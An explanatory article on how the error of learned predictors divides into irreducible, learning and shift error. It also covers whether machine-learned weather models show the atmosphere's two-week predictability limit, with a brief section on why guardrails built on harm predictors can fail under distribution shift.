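# How accurate learned predictors can be in use, and what unpredictable events leave uncertain

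## What prediction error is made of

A learned predictor is a computer program that uses records of earlier cases to estimate how likely something is in a new one. Weather services use them to forecast storms, hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, and every chatbot is built around one that estimates the next word of a text. Even the best predictors, which are very accurate, are sometimes wrong. The theory of prediction error is about what those mistakes consist of, starting with whether a better predictor could have avoided them.

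Some prediction errors happen because the model had too few examples to learn from, or because it met a kind of case that its examples did not include. More data and better training may reduce these errors. Others happen because the outcome was still open given everything the predictor had to go on, as with the toss of a fair coin, and more data and training will never reduce those. Anyone who means to rely on a predictor therefore needs to know how much of its error is of each kind.

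### Scores and calibration

Most predictors answer with a probability, and a single outcome can hardly show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 90 percent chance and the day stays dry, that may have been the one dry day in ten. Predictors therefore have to be judged over many forecasts, and two scores are standard. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores 0.105 if it rains and 2.303 if it doesn't. Lower is better on both scores, and a forecaster gets the best expected score on either by stating the true probability.

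Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 20 percent happen 20 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. A calibrated forecaster can still know almost nothing. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows this with a small numerical example that is easy to restate in terms of rain.

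Suppose half of all days have low pressure and a 0.9 chance of rain, and the other half have high pressure and a 0.1 chance. A forecaster without a barometer, who knows only that it rains on half of all days, forecasts 0.5 every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their mean squared error is 0.25, since each is off by 0.5. A forecaster with a barometer forecasts 0.9 on low-pressure days and 0.1 on high-pressure days. These forecasts are also calibrated, but their mean squared error is 0.09.

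### The split

The forecaster with the barometer states the true chances and still pays 0.09. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, set out the algebra behind that number. Write Y for the outcome, 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Write X for the information set, meaning everything the predictor has before it answers, r(X) for the true chance of rain given X, and p(X) for the forecast. The miss on any one day is then

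Y − p = (Y − r) − (p − r).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket and a cross term, −2(Y − r)(p − r). The cross term averages to zero: among days with the same X the bracket (p − r) never varies, and Y averages exactly r. As for the square of (Y − r), it equals (1 − r)² with chance r and r² with chance 1 − r, which comes to r(1 − r). So

expected Brier score = average of r(1 − r) + average of (p − r)².

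The term r(1 − r) does not depend on the forecast p, so a forecaster cannot lower it with the information at hand. This is the irreducible error. It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when r is one half. On both kinds of day in the example it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining term is the squared difference between p and r, which a better predictor could remove. A model that had a barometer but too few past days to learn from might forecast 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, which would add 0.01 to its error. This addition is learning error, the further error a model makes on situations like its training data because data, model or computation are limited.

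Log loss divides the same way. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, gives the identity

expected log loss = H(Y | X) + average of KL(r ‖ p).

H(Y | X) is the conditional entropy, the expected log loss from forecasting the true chances. It measures how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who knows X and makes perfect use of it. For a single chance r it is −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r), which is 0.325 on either kind of day. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)), which is the extra expected log loss from forecasting p when the true chance is r. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals r. For a forecaster who always says 0.5 it is 0.368, so the total is 0.693, the logarithm of 2.

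### Irreducible, given what?

How much error is irreducible always depends on the information the forecaster has. Without a barometer, the best possible forecast is 0.5 every day, and the whole 0.25 is irreducible. A barometer makes 0.16 of that reducible. Adding a radar picture taken an hour before, good enough to put the chance of rain at either 0.99 or 0.01, lowers the irreducible error to about 0.01. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) contains the general theorem that a larger information set always yields better ideal forecasts, unless the smaller one already yields the same forecasts. Nakatani and Hashimoto add that as information grows, the ideal forecaster's Brier score falls by exactly as much as the variance of the forecasts rises. In the barometer example, the forecasts change from 0.5 every day to either 0.9 or 0.1, which raises their variance from 0 to 0.16.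 Whether the error could ever reach zero depends on the subject. In the atmosphere, tiny unmeasured differences grow until they decide the weather, so no set of instruments will eliminate the error at long range.

All this concerns ideal forecasters. A learned model has to estimate r(X) from a finite record, and each extra measurement leaves fewer past days for each combination of values, which can make predictions worse until the record grows. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the tradeoff with a plot of two classes that overlap on one feature. Adding a second feature separates the classes, so less is left to chance, but it also creates regions where the model has no examples.

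A score alone does not show how much of the error is avoidable, because we observe only whether it rained, not r(X). Two forecasters can issue identical forecasts and both get a Brier score of 0.25, even though one has no barometer and could not have done better, while the other has a barometer but never looks at it, so 0.16 of the score is avoidable.

The difference between two predictors' scores is more informative than a single score. When both have the same information and face the same cases, the irreducible error is the same for both, so any gap in their scores comes from the predictors themselves. If a new model beats the old one on the same inputs, this shows that some of the old error was reducible. Failure to beat it shows much less, because the old model may already be close to the irreducible error, or nobody may have found the right method yet. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado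 suggest substituting a strong reference model for the unknown r(X) and computing the parts of the error from that. The estimate is only as good as the reference, since any regularity the reference misses can be counted as chance. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) reports this bias in widely used methods, which overstate the part due to chance and understate the part due to the model.

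### When the situations in use are different

So far the forecaster has worked in the climate that supplied the records. A predictor's accuracy in practice depends on the deployment distribution, meaning the situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. Suppose one day in ten in use is of a kind missing from the records, such as a high-pressure day with a warm wind off the sea. On these days the model gives 0.1, but the true chance is 0.9. Irreducible error stays at 0.09, since r(1 − r) is the same for 0.9 as for 0.1. The squared gap on these days is 0.64, and a tenth of that is 0.064, so the score rises to 0.154. The added 0.064 is shift error, the error a model makes because the situations in use differ from those it learned from.

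| Forecaster (errors measured against someone who can tell all the days apart) | Brier: irreducible + further | Log loss: irreducible + further |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.9 and 0.1, familiar days only | 0.09 + 0 | 0.325 + 0 |
| Gives 0.8 and 0.2, familiar days only | 0.09 + 0.01 | 0.325 + 0.037 |
| Gives 0.5 every day | 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.325 + 0.368 |
| Gives 0.9 and 0.1, one day in ten new | 0.09 + 0.064 | 0.325 + 0.176 |

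The choice of score matters most when a model is confident and wrong. If the model had given the new days a chance of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the shift error would have risen from 0.064 to 0.081 in the Brier score and from 0.176 to 0.589 in log loss. A single forecast can add at most 1 to the Brier score before averaging, but log loss has no upper limit.

Calibration also gets worse, because forecasts of 0.1 now cover both the ordinary dry days and the new ones, and it rains after about 25 percent of them. Replacing every forecast of 0.1 with 0.25 would fix the calibration but recover only 0.012 of the 0.064. The other 0.052 remains until the model can distinguish sea-wind days from ordinary dry ones. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that, in general, recalibration corrects the forecast probabilities but cannot restore a distinction that the forecast has already lost.

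Statisticians sort shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the chance of the outcome, given the input, stays the same. For example, the sea wind always brought rain, but the records included no days with a sea wind. In concept shift, the link between input and outcome changes, so the same barometer reading implies a different chance of rain. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but each outcome still looks as it did before. Suppose the chance of rain rises from 50 to 80 percent, while nine rainy days in ten still have low pressure and nine dry days in ten still have high pressure. By Bayes' rule, the chance of rain on a high-pressure day is then 0.31, so a model that still gives 0.1 is wrong even though the barometer works. A predictor can also cause a shift when people act on its forecasts and so change what happens.

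More data of the kind a model already has may not help. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction. All the training cases come from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In another region, a hidden bit determines the outcome. No number of training cases reveals the bit, because it has no effect in the training region, but a single observation from the other region does. Young also works out a noisy version in which a small fraction of the training cases come from the other region. The number of cases the model needs is then inversely proportional to that fraction. If a kind of day makes up one record in ten thousand, the model can learn almost nothing specific to it until it has tens of thousands of records.

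### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers mostly divide these sources of error into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about the process. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the distinction to two old interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Later papers often cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2019 survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of outcomes for each input. Under this definition, measuring more features can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty in this sense is the same as irreducible error, while epistemic uncertainty covers the sources of both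 learning error and shift error.

The usual way of estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty uses only the models' forecasts, not the outcomes. Suppose two models fit the records equally well, but one gives a 0.9 probability of rain tomorrow and the other gives 0.1. Their average forecast is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693, while each model's own forecast has an entropy of 0.325. The method counts 0.325 as aleatoric and the remaining 0.368, which comes from the models' disagreement, as epistemic. If both models had given 0.5, the average forecast would have been the same, but the method would have counted all 0.693 as aleatoric.

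This recipe is ingenious, but it fails where it is most needed. On a sea-wind day, every model trained on the old records may give 0.1, so the recipe finds no disagreement. Young proves that disagreement within an ensemble, a set of separately trained models, can shrink to nothing while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates also don't separate well in practice. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites tests of twelve methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they ranked cases in nearly the same order. Kirchhof and colleagues also describe a chatbot that can ask its user a follow-up question. Uncertainty about what the user left out is irreducible if the chatbot must answer now and reducible if it may ask first. They recommend that researchers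 start from the particular source of uncertainty, or from the task at hand, and choose an estimator to suit.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that these two terms are too few, because researchers need at least four concepts: how uncertain a model's prediction is, how much of that uncertainty new data would remove, how well the model performs, and how much the real outcomes vary. Papers use the same two terms for different concepts on this list. Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from a decision and a loss function. They define a model's uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, calculated from the model's own probabilities. This gives variance for squared error and entropy for log loss. The reducible part is the amount this uncertainty is expected to fall if more data are collected in a specified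 way. Performance has to be judged with outside evidence, because the model's own probabilities may be wrong. On the sea-wind days, for example, a forecast of 0.1 implies an expected Brier score of 0.09, but the actual expected score is 0.73.

*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, makes a more radical proposal. It drops the two categories and treats a forecast as a price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The prices must be coherent, so that nobody can combine bets into a sure profit, and a Sceptic with limited information must be unable to make money from them in the long run. Calibration is then always relative to a class of tests. In the rain example above, a Sceptic with no barometer cannot profit from a forecaster who always says 0.5, but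 a Sceptic with one buys on low-pressure days, sells on high-pressure days, and makes 0.4 a ticket on average. Verma argues the same case at length in the essay *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also using rain as the illustration, and concludes that tests can refute a forecaster but never certify one, since a forecaster who survives may only have met weak Sceptics.

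These criticisms apply more to models' estimates of their own uncertainty than to the split of the Brier score, which compares forecasts with how often the event occurs among cases with the same X. But when X is a patient's whole medical record or a page of text, no case occurs twice, so nobody can count that frequency. Evaluators can then only try tests and report the faults they find, and the relativistic account is a fair description of that. The account also requires anyone who calls an error irreducible to say which information set they mean.

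### From accurate prediction to safety

Many arguments that an AI system is safe rely on prediction and have the same form. A predictor estimates the chance that each possible action causes harm, and a check called a guardrail blocks any action or answer whose predicted chance of harm is above a limit. The argument is that the predictor is accurate where people use it, so the system avoids foreseeable harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that machines able to detect their own limits would be useful where they perform well and harmless where they do not, but that building them is an open problem.

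The argument has two weak points. One is harm that nobody could have foreseen from the information available. A stricter limit reduces this harm only by also blocking many harmless actions, and the predictor may not represent some of it at all. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories. The model assigns no probability to a kind of harm that these leave out. The other weak point is harm that the model wrongly rates as unlikely because of learning error or shift error. Here the argument depends on the premise that the predictor is accurate in use. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* notes that engineers and policymakers must often judge a system before real-world tests are possible. They then have to accept the premise without such tests.

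Suppose the harm is a soaked crowd, and the guardrail cancels an outdoor concert whenever the predicted chance of rain is above 0.2. Over 1,000 days in use, it cancels the concerts on the 450 low-pressure days and lets the other 550 go ahead. Rain falls on about 45 of the 450 concerts held on ordinary high-pressure days, and no one with only a barometer could have picked them out. It also falls on about 90 of the 100 concerts held on sea-wind days. The sea-wind days are a tenth of the total but account for two thirds of the soaked crowds, even though the Brier score over the whole period is 0.154, still much better than the 0.25 of a forecaster with no barometer.

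## Weather forecasts and the two-week limit

Weather is the best-studied case of a limit to prediction. Weather services have compared computer forecasts with the actual weather for decades, and researchers can run an experiment that few other subjects allow. They start a simulated atmosphere twice from nearly identical states and measure how long the two runs take to become as different as two unrelated days from the same season. Since the 1960s, the usual result has been two weeks or a little more. Learned models now forecast better than the physics-based models that produced that figure, but several of them show no limit in the same experiment, and researchers disagree about what that means.

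### Why halving the error buys less and less

A forecast starts from an analysis, which is a weather service's best estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. The analysis is always slightly wrong, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, the error grows. In the simplest kind of chaos a small error doubles at regular intervals, so an error of size e becomes e × 2^(t/d) after t days, where d is the doubling time. If the forecast is useless once the error reaches size E, it stays useful for

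T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, report that errors as large as those in today's analyses double in about one day. Halving the starting error therefore extends a forecast by about a day, and halving it again adds another. If this continued however small the error became, enough halvings would extend a forecast to any date, and chaos would make long forecasts difficult but set no limit on their length.

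The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that smaller forecast errors double faster. Small errors are mostly about small features of the weather, which change quickly. A thundercloud can form and collapse within an hour or two, while a storm system a thousand kilometres across takes days to develop. An error about the cloud soon spreads to its surroundings, then to the storm system, and finally to the planet-wide flow.

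Whether this produces a limit depends on how the wind's energy varies with the size of its features. Let k be the number of waves of a given size that fit around the Earth, so a larger k means smaller features. In *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025) summarise Lorenz's result that predictability is unlimited if energy falls off as k^(−3), as it does at large scales, but finite if energy falls off as k^(−5/3), as it does below a few hundred kilometres.

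The usual explanation is that an error takes roughly one turnover time, the time in which an eddy goes round once, to spread from features of one size to features twice as large. The turnover time is proportional to 1/√(k³E(k)), where E(k) is the energy at wavenumber k. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−3), the turnover time is the same at every size. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), the turnover time is proportional to k^(−2/3), so each halving of size multiplies it by 0.63. In that case, if resolving features half as large as before extends the forecast by ten hours, the next halving adds 6.3 hours, the one after that 4 hours, and so on. Infinitely many halvings would add a total of 10/(1 − 0.63), or about 27 hours.

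Selz and Craig reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this accelerating growth from small scales, as distinct from ordinary chaos, in which errors double at fixed intervals. They describe three stages. Tiny errors first grow inside showers and thunderstorms, where condensing vapour releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the two copies of the atmosphere have entirely different clouds. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops then carry the differences outward. Finally, the differences grow along with the large weather systems until, after about two weeks, the two copies have nothing in common even in their planetary flow. Today's forecasts skip the early stages because their starting errors are already large. By an earlier estimate that Selz and Craig cite, the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

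### Where the two weeks come from

The two-week figure predates Lorenz's explanation of it. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. Extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 calculation used a simplified turbulence model that left out friction-like losses and the temperature contrasts that drive mid-latitude storms. Later critics judged the calculation a good illustration but a poor way to estimate the limit, and Lorenz came to agree.

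Models that include these processes give slightly longer limits. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting today's error in starting conditions tenfold would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. In twin experiments by Judt and others, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Buizza and Leutbecher found skill to about 23 days in ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Averaging the forecasts extends their skill by cancelling some of the random error.

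These numbers depend partly on definitions and even more on the variable being forecast. Selz and Craig get 12 to 13 days from a physics-based model because they call a forecast useless once the spread between runs reaches a quarter of its final level. Kieu (2024) points out in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* that the two-week figure traditionally refers to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a smooth field that reflects the large-scale flow. Rainfall from individual storm systems is predictable for only a day or two, and the strength of a tropical cyclone for one to three days once the cyclone has reached its peak.

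The two-week limit is the claim that, beyond about two weeks, the best possible forecast of the large-scale flow on a particular day is the average for the season, whatever data a real observing network could supply. If so, the error in that forecast is irreducible given any such data.

### How good learned models have become

A physics-based model solves the equations of air motion in time steps of seconds or minutes. A learned weather model is a neural network, usually trained on about forty years of past analyses, that predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures of skill, using a tiny fraction of the computing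 power.

The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's weather model in June 2025. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a preliminary comparison over 13 storms of that season. The model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the GFS, the main US physics-based model. The center's own review of the season ranked DeepMind's model first for storm tracks, according to *The future of forecasting AI emerges as top hurricane model in 2025* (ClickOrlando, 2026).

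In the 2026 season up to September 6, DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the center's official forecasts of storm strength, and the center's own blend of models, HCCA, did better than both, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In August, Google DeepMind (2026) showed in *Nature* that the model's three-day cyclone forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

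The first Atlantic hurricane of the season, Isaias, came in October. Conventional models at first forecast a path towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). National Hurricane Center forecasters had relied on DeepMind's model. They predicted a Category 2 hurricane in their first advisory, before the storm had a name, when most physics-based models showed a weaker storm, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Isaias was a Category 2 hurricane when it reached land.

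One storm is weak evidence, but the season averages show that much of the older models' error was reducible. The GFS and DeepMind's model both start from estimates of the current atmosphere based on much the same observations, so most of the gap between 165 and 360 miles must come from the models. Part of the gap exists because the DeepMind figure is for the average of an ensemble, and averaging lowers the typical error.

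Training on past weather does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather centre's learned model was excellent on hurricane tracks in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity. Dan Brown, who runs operations at the Hurricane Center, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Forecasters therefore still blend several models.

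All these forecasts reach five days ahead at most, well inside the two-week limit, so they cannot test it.

### Vonich and Hakim's four-week hindcasts

Vonich and Hakim tested whether any starting state, however hard to find, would let a learned model follow the real weather for longer than two weeks. They used a small version of GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, with grid points one degree apart. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. It was trained on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of past weather. All the forecasts in the experiment were for 2020.

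Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can calculate how a small change to any number in the starting state would change the error of the forecast days later. Vonich and Hakim began with the ERA5 state for a given date, ran GraphCast two days forward, and measured the squared error L against what ERA5 shows for those two days. They then moved the starting state x a small step in the direction that lowered the error:

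new x = x − η × ∂L/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's internal weights, applied here to the network's input while the weights stay fixed. After up to 100 such steps they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued from the improved state. Going straight to a long forecast works badly, because the error then depends on the start in too complicated a way for gradient descent to find its way down.

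They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, with forecasts of up to 14 days. At ten days, forecasts from the tuned starting conditions had 86 percent less squared error than forecasts from the original ones, and the reduction ranged from 77 to 91 percent across start times. For 61 of the dates, they repeated the tuning with more precise arithmetic and extended it to 32 days. The average error for these dates at day 15 was about the same as that of ordinary forecasts at day 5.

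The researchers measured how long the skill lasted using the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average across the globe. It is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for an unrelated pattern, and meteorologists commonly treat 0.6 as the threshold of useful skill. For the 500-hectopascal height, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically detectable for 33 days.

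These were hindcasts, forecasts of weather that had already happened, and the tuning used that weather. The information set therefore included the weather being forecast, to the extent that the starting state could encode it. A starting state on this grid holds roughly ten million adjustable numbers. Weather services adjust their starting states in a similar way to fit recent observations, but they cannot fit them to the coming month's weather, which has not yet been observed.

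Little of this gain seems available to a forecaster in advance. The adjustments have a common part, which mostly strengthens the Hadley circulation, the overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics. A forecaster could apply this part to any new forecast, but when Vonich and Hakim added it to every original start, the error fell by only 1 to 2 percent. The rest is specific to each date, and for temperature and wind, little of it remains in the adjustments for starts a day or two later. Tuning much beyond 14 days also required more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits, and no weather instrument comes near that precision.

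To test whether the tuned states were closer to the true atmosphere or merely suited GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim also gave them to Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei with a different design. At four days, where the benefit peaked, the tuned states cut Pangu-Weather's error by 21 percent and GraphCast's by 62 percent, so about a third of the improvement carried over. Some individual Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. The real correction may be larger than this suggests, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states and does not use vertical wind, or smaller, because both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its faults. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the tuning corrected a mixture of errors in the analysis and errors in GraphCast.

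Their result proves that GraphCast can track the real large-scale weather for four weeks from some starting states that differ from ERA5 by about the normal error in an analysis. They argue that no such state should exist if errors in small features destroyed all predictability within two weeks. They think the most natural explanation is that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least four weeks and that small-scale errors affect it only weakly.

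That conclusion goes further than the evidence. GraphCast is itself chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim added slight random noise to its starting states, the resulting differences doubled about once a day. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the tuned states succeed by "shadowing". In a chaotic system, an inexact trajectory can often stay close to an exact one that began from a slightly different point, and the tuning may find the GraphCast trajectory that happens to stay close to the real weather.

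But shadowing is possible even if the weather is unpredictable. Suppose a hundred different outcomes three weeks from now are all compatible with today's observations, and GraphCast has a starting state that leads to each. Someone who later learns the outcome can always find the matching start, but nobody today can tell which of the hundred is right. One way to check would be to tune GraphCast's starting state towards weather that did not happen, such as an alternative run from a physics-based ensemble. If that worked equally well, the 27.5 days would measure the model's flexibility rather than the atmosphere's predictability.

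### Learned models without a butterfly effect

Selz and Craig measured how very small errors grow in learned models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), they reported that errors of present-day size grew in a learned model much as they do in physics-based ones, but tiny errors did not show the rapid early growth found in physics-based models. If the learned model were correct, the atmosphere would have no limit of predictability.

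In 2026 they extended the test to six models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora, FourCastNet, GenCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM combines a physics-based core with a neural network for clouds and other small-scale processes. They compared the six with ICON, a physics-based model from Germany, and ran each model five times from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the present uncertainty. In the most detailed version of ICON, the spread between the runs, measured as the variance of the wind, grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining.

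None of the learned models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some rapid early growth, but it came from numerical noise that was spread evenly over the map and unrelated to rain. This growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

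They then shrank the starting differences in steps, from today's full uncertainty to a thousandth of it, and recorded how long each model's runs stayed close enough to be useful. In ICON, the gains were steady at first, shrank once the starting error fell below about a tenth of today's, and stopped at the limit of 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, each reduction added as much time as the one before, with no sign of a limit. GraphCast levelled off at about 15 days on graphics chips and 17 on ordinary processors, and a limit that depends on the type of chip cannot be a property of the atmosphere.

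Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran a related test in September on four newer models designed to produce ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the European centre's AIFS-ENS, and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. In all four, errors spread from small to large scales over five days, as they should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence is clearest in NeuralGCM, whose spread at 400 kilometres began more than ten times too small and stayed too small. The other three began with so much spread at that scale that it could not grow further, so the test was weak for them. Both studies used a single starting date, June 26, 2021, though the forecasts covered the whole globe and so included many kinds of weather.

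The six models differed in size, design and training method, but all were trained on analyses, and Selz and Craig blame this shared training data. Each analysis differs from the true atmosphere by the full present-day uncertainty, which is a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, so the data cannot show what such small differences lead to. A network that minimises its average error on these data will learn the average outcome over all the states it cannot distinguish, and will produce nearly identical forecasts from nearly identical starting states.

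### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose a different cause in the training data, which would also explain why the forecasts are so good. They arrived at it by training networks to run the weather backwards, predicting one day's state from the next day's. These networks had the same design and training data as a forecasting network, with only the input and target swapped.

On ERA5 data, the backward network kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward network. Running the calculation backwards should be practically impossible, because it has to magnify the small differences that friction and mixing steadily erase in the atmosphere. For example, a ripple of temperature along a metal bar fades as e^(−κk²t), where k is larger for finer ripples and κ measures how well the bar conducts heat. With time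 reversed, the ripple grows as e^(κk²t), so the finest errors, including the computer's rounding errors, blow up almost at once.

To find out why, they turned to Lorenz 96, a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a miniature atmosphere. It has eight slow variables X, arranged in a ring, which stand for the large-scale weather. Each is linked to 32 fast variables Y, which stand for clouds and other small features. With the settings that Hassanzadeh and colleagues used, the equations are

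dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (the sum of the 32 Y's linked to Xᵢ)

dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yⱼ + Xᵢ.

The products move disturbances around the ring, the terms −Xᵢ and −10 Yⱼ act like friction, and the constant 20 supplies energy. Small features lose energy ten times as fast as large ones. This system is very useful because the experimenter knows the truth exactly and can decide how much of it to give a network.

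Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of identical design, six to predict forward in time and six to predict backward. Some learned from X alone and others from X and Y together, with time steps equivalent to between 36 minutes and 6 hours of real weather. Training on X alone with the longest step most closely matches how real weather models learn, and the networks trained this way behaved like those models. They forecast well and predicted the past, and tiny errors grew slowly in them. In the networks trained on both X and Y with the shortest step, tiny errors grew rapidly, backward prediction failed as it should, and forecasts of X were about seven times less accurate.

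The measured growth rates show how large the difference is. Taking one time unit of the equations as five days, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues do, the rates convert to these doubling times for very small errors in X:

| System | Variables | Time step | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true equations | X and Y | 36 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Network with complete data | X and Y | 36 minutes | about 3 hours |
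| Network without small scales | X only | 36 minutes | about 27 hours |
| Network without small scales | X only | 6 hours | about 30 hours |

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a real weather model made up of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its designers meant the shorter steps only to fill in the hours between the longer ones, but Hassanzadeh's team ran each network on its own. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1 hour, useful skill fell from 9.3 days to 2.0 days. Tiny errors also began to grow rapidly, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones, much as they do in ICON.

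They attribute both the accuracy and the missing butterfly effect to coarse training data. Data at widely spaced points and times leave out small, fast features but still reflect their average effect on the large-scale weather. A network can learn this average effect without simulating the features, which avoids the rapid error growth they cause. Physics-based models must either simulate small features or approximate them with hand-built formulas, which is why finer grids usually make these models more accurate. Backward prediction also works because the coarse data leave out most of the scales where friction destroys information about the past.

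This account has an advantage over Selz and Craig's. The Lorenz 96 data contain no analysis errors, and the twelve networks all minimised the same kind of average error, yet whether they showed the butterfly effect depended only on how complete the data were. Errors in real analyses may contribute to the absence of the butterfly effect, but they are not needed to explain it.

More information can never make the ideal forecast worse, so the networks that received both X and Y should have been able to forecast X better. Their extra error was learning error. Some of it was present from the first step. With the same 36-minute step, the network with all 264 variables had nearly seven times as much error in X as the network with eight. Fast error growth then magnified these mistakes. Pangu-Weather's four networks all start from the same kind of state, so the fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days is also due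 to learning error. The one-hour network needs 48 steps to forecast two days ahead, while the 24-hour network needs two, and each step adds a little error. Kieu had already found in 2024 that a simple network trained to forecast the target day directly beat one that reached it in many small steps.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour Pangu-Weather network has the real butterfly effect. Its fastest error growth does not always coincide with rain, it produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and some of the growth near the poles is simply instability. The Lorenz 96 experiments support their account better, because in those they could change the data while keeping everything else the same.

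### Good forecasts from a model that is wrong about predictability

Training and testing measure how close a weather model's forecasts come to the outcome when they start from an ordinary analysis. Neither measures how accurate the forecasts would be if the analysis were a thousand times better. A model can therefore score well and still misrepresent how predictable the weather is, as Pangu-Weather did. The irreducible part of a forecast's error depends on the atmosphere and the observations, and the model's sensitivity to small changes in its starting conditions is not a reliable measure of it.

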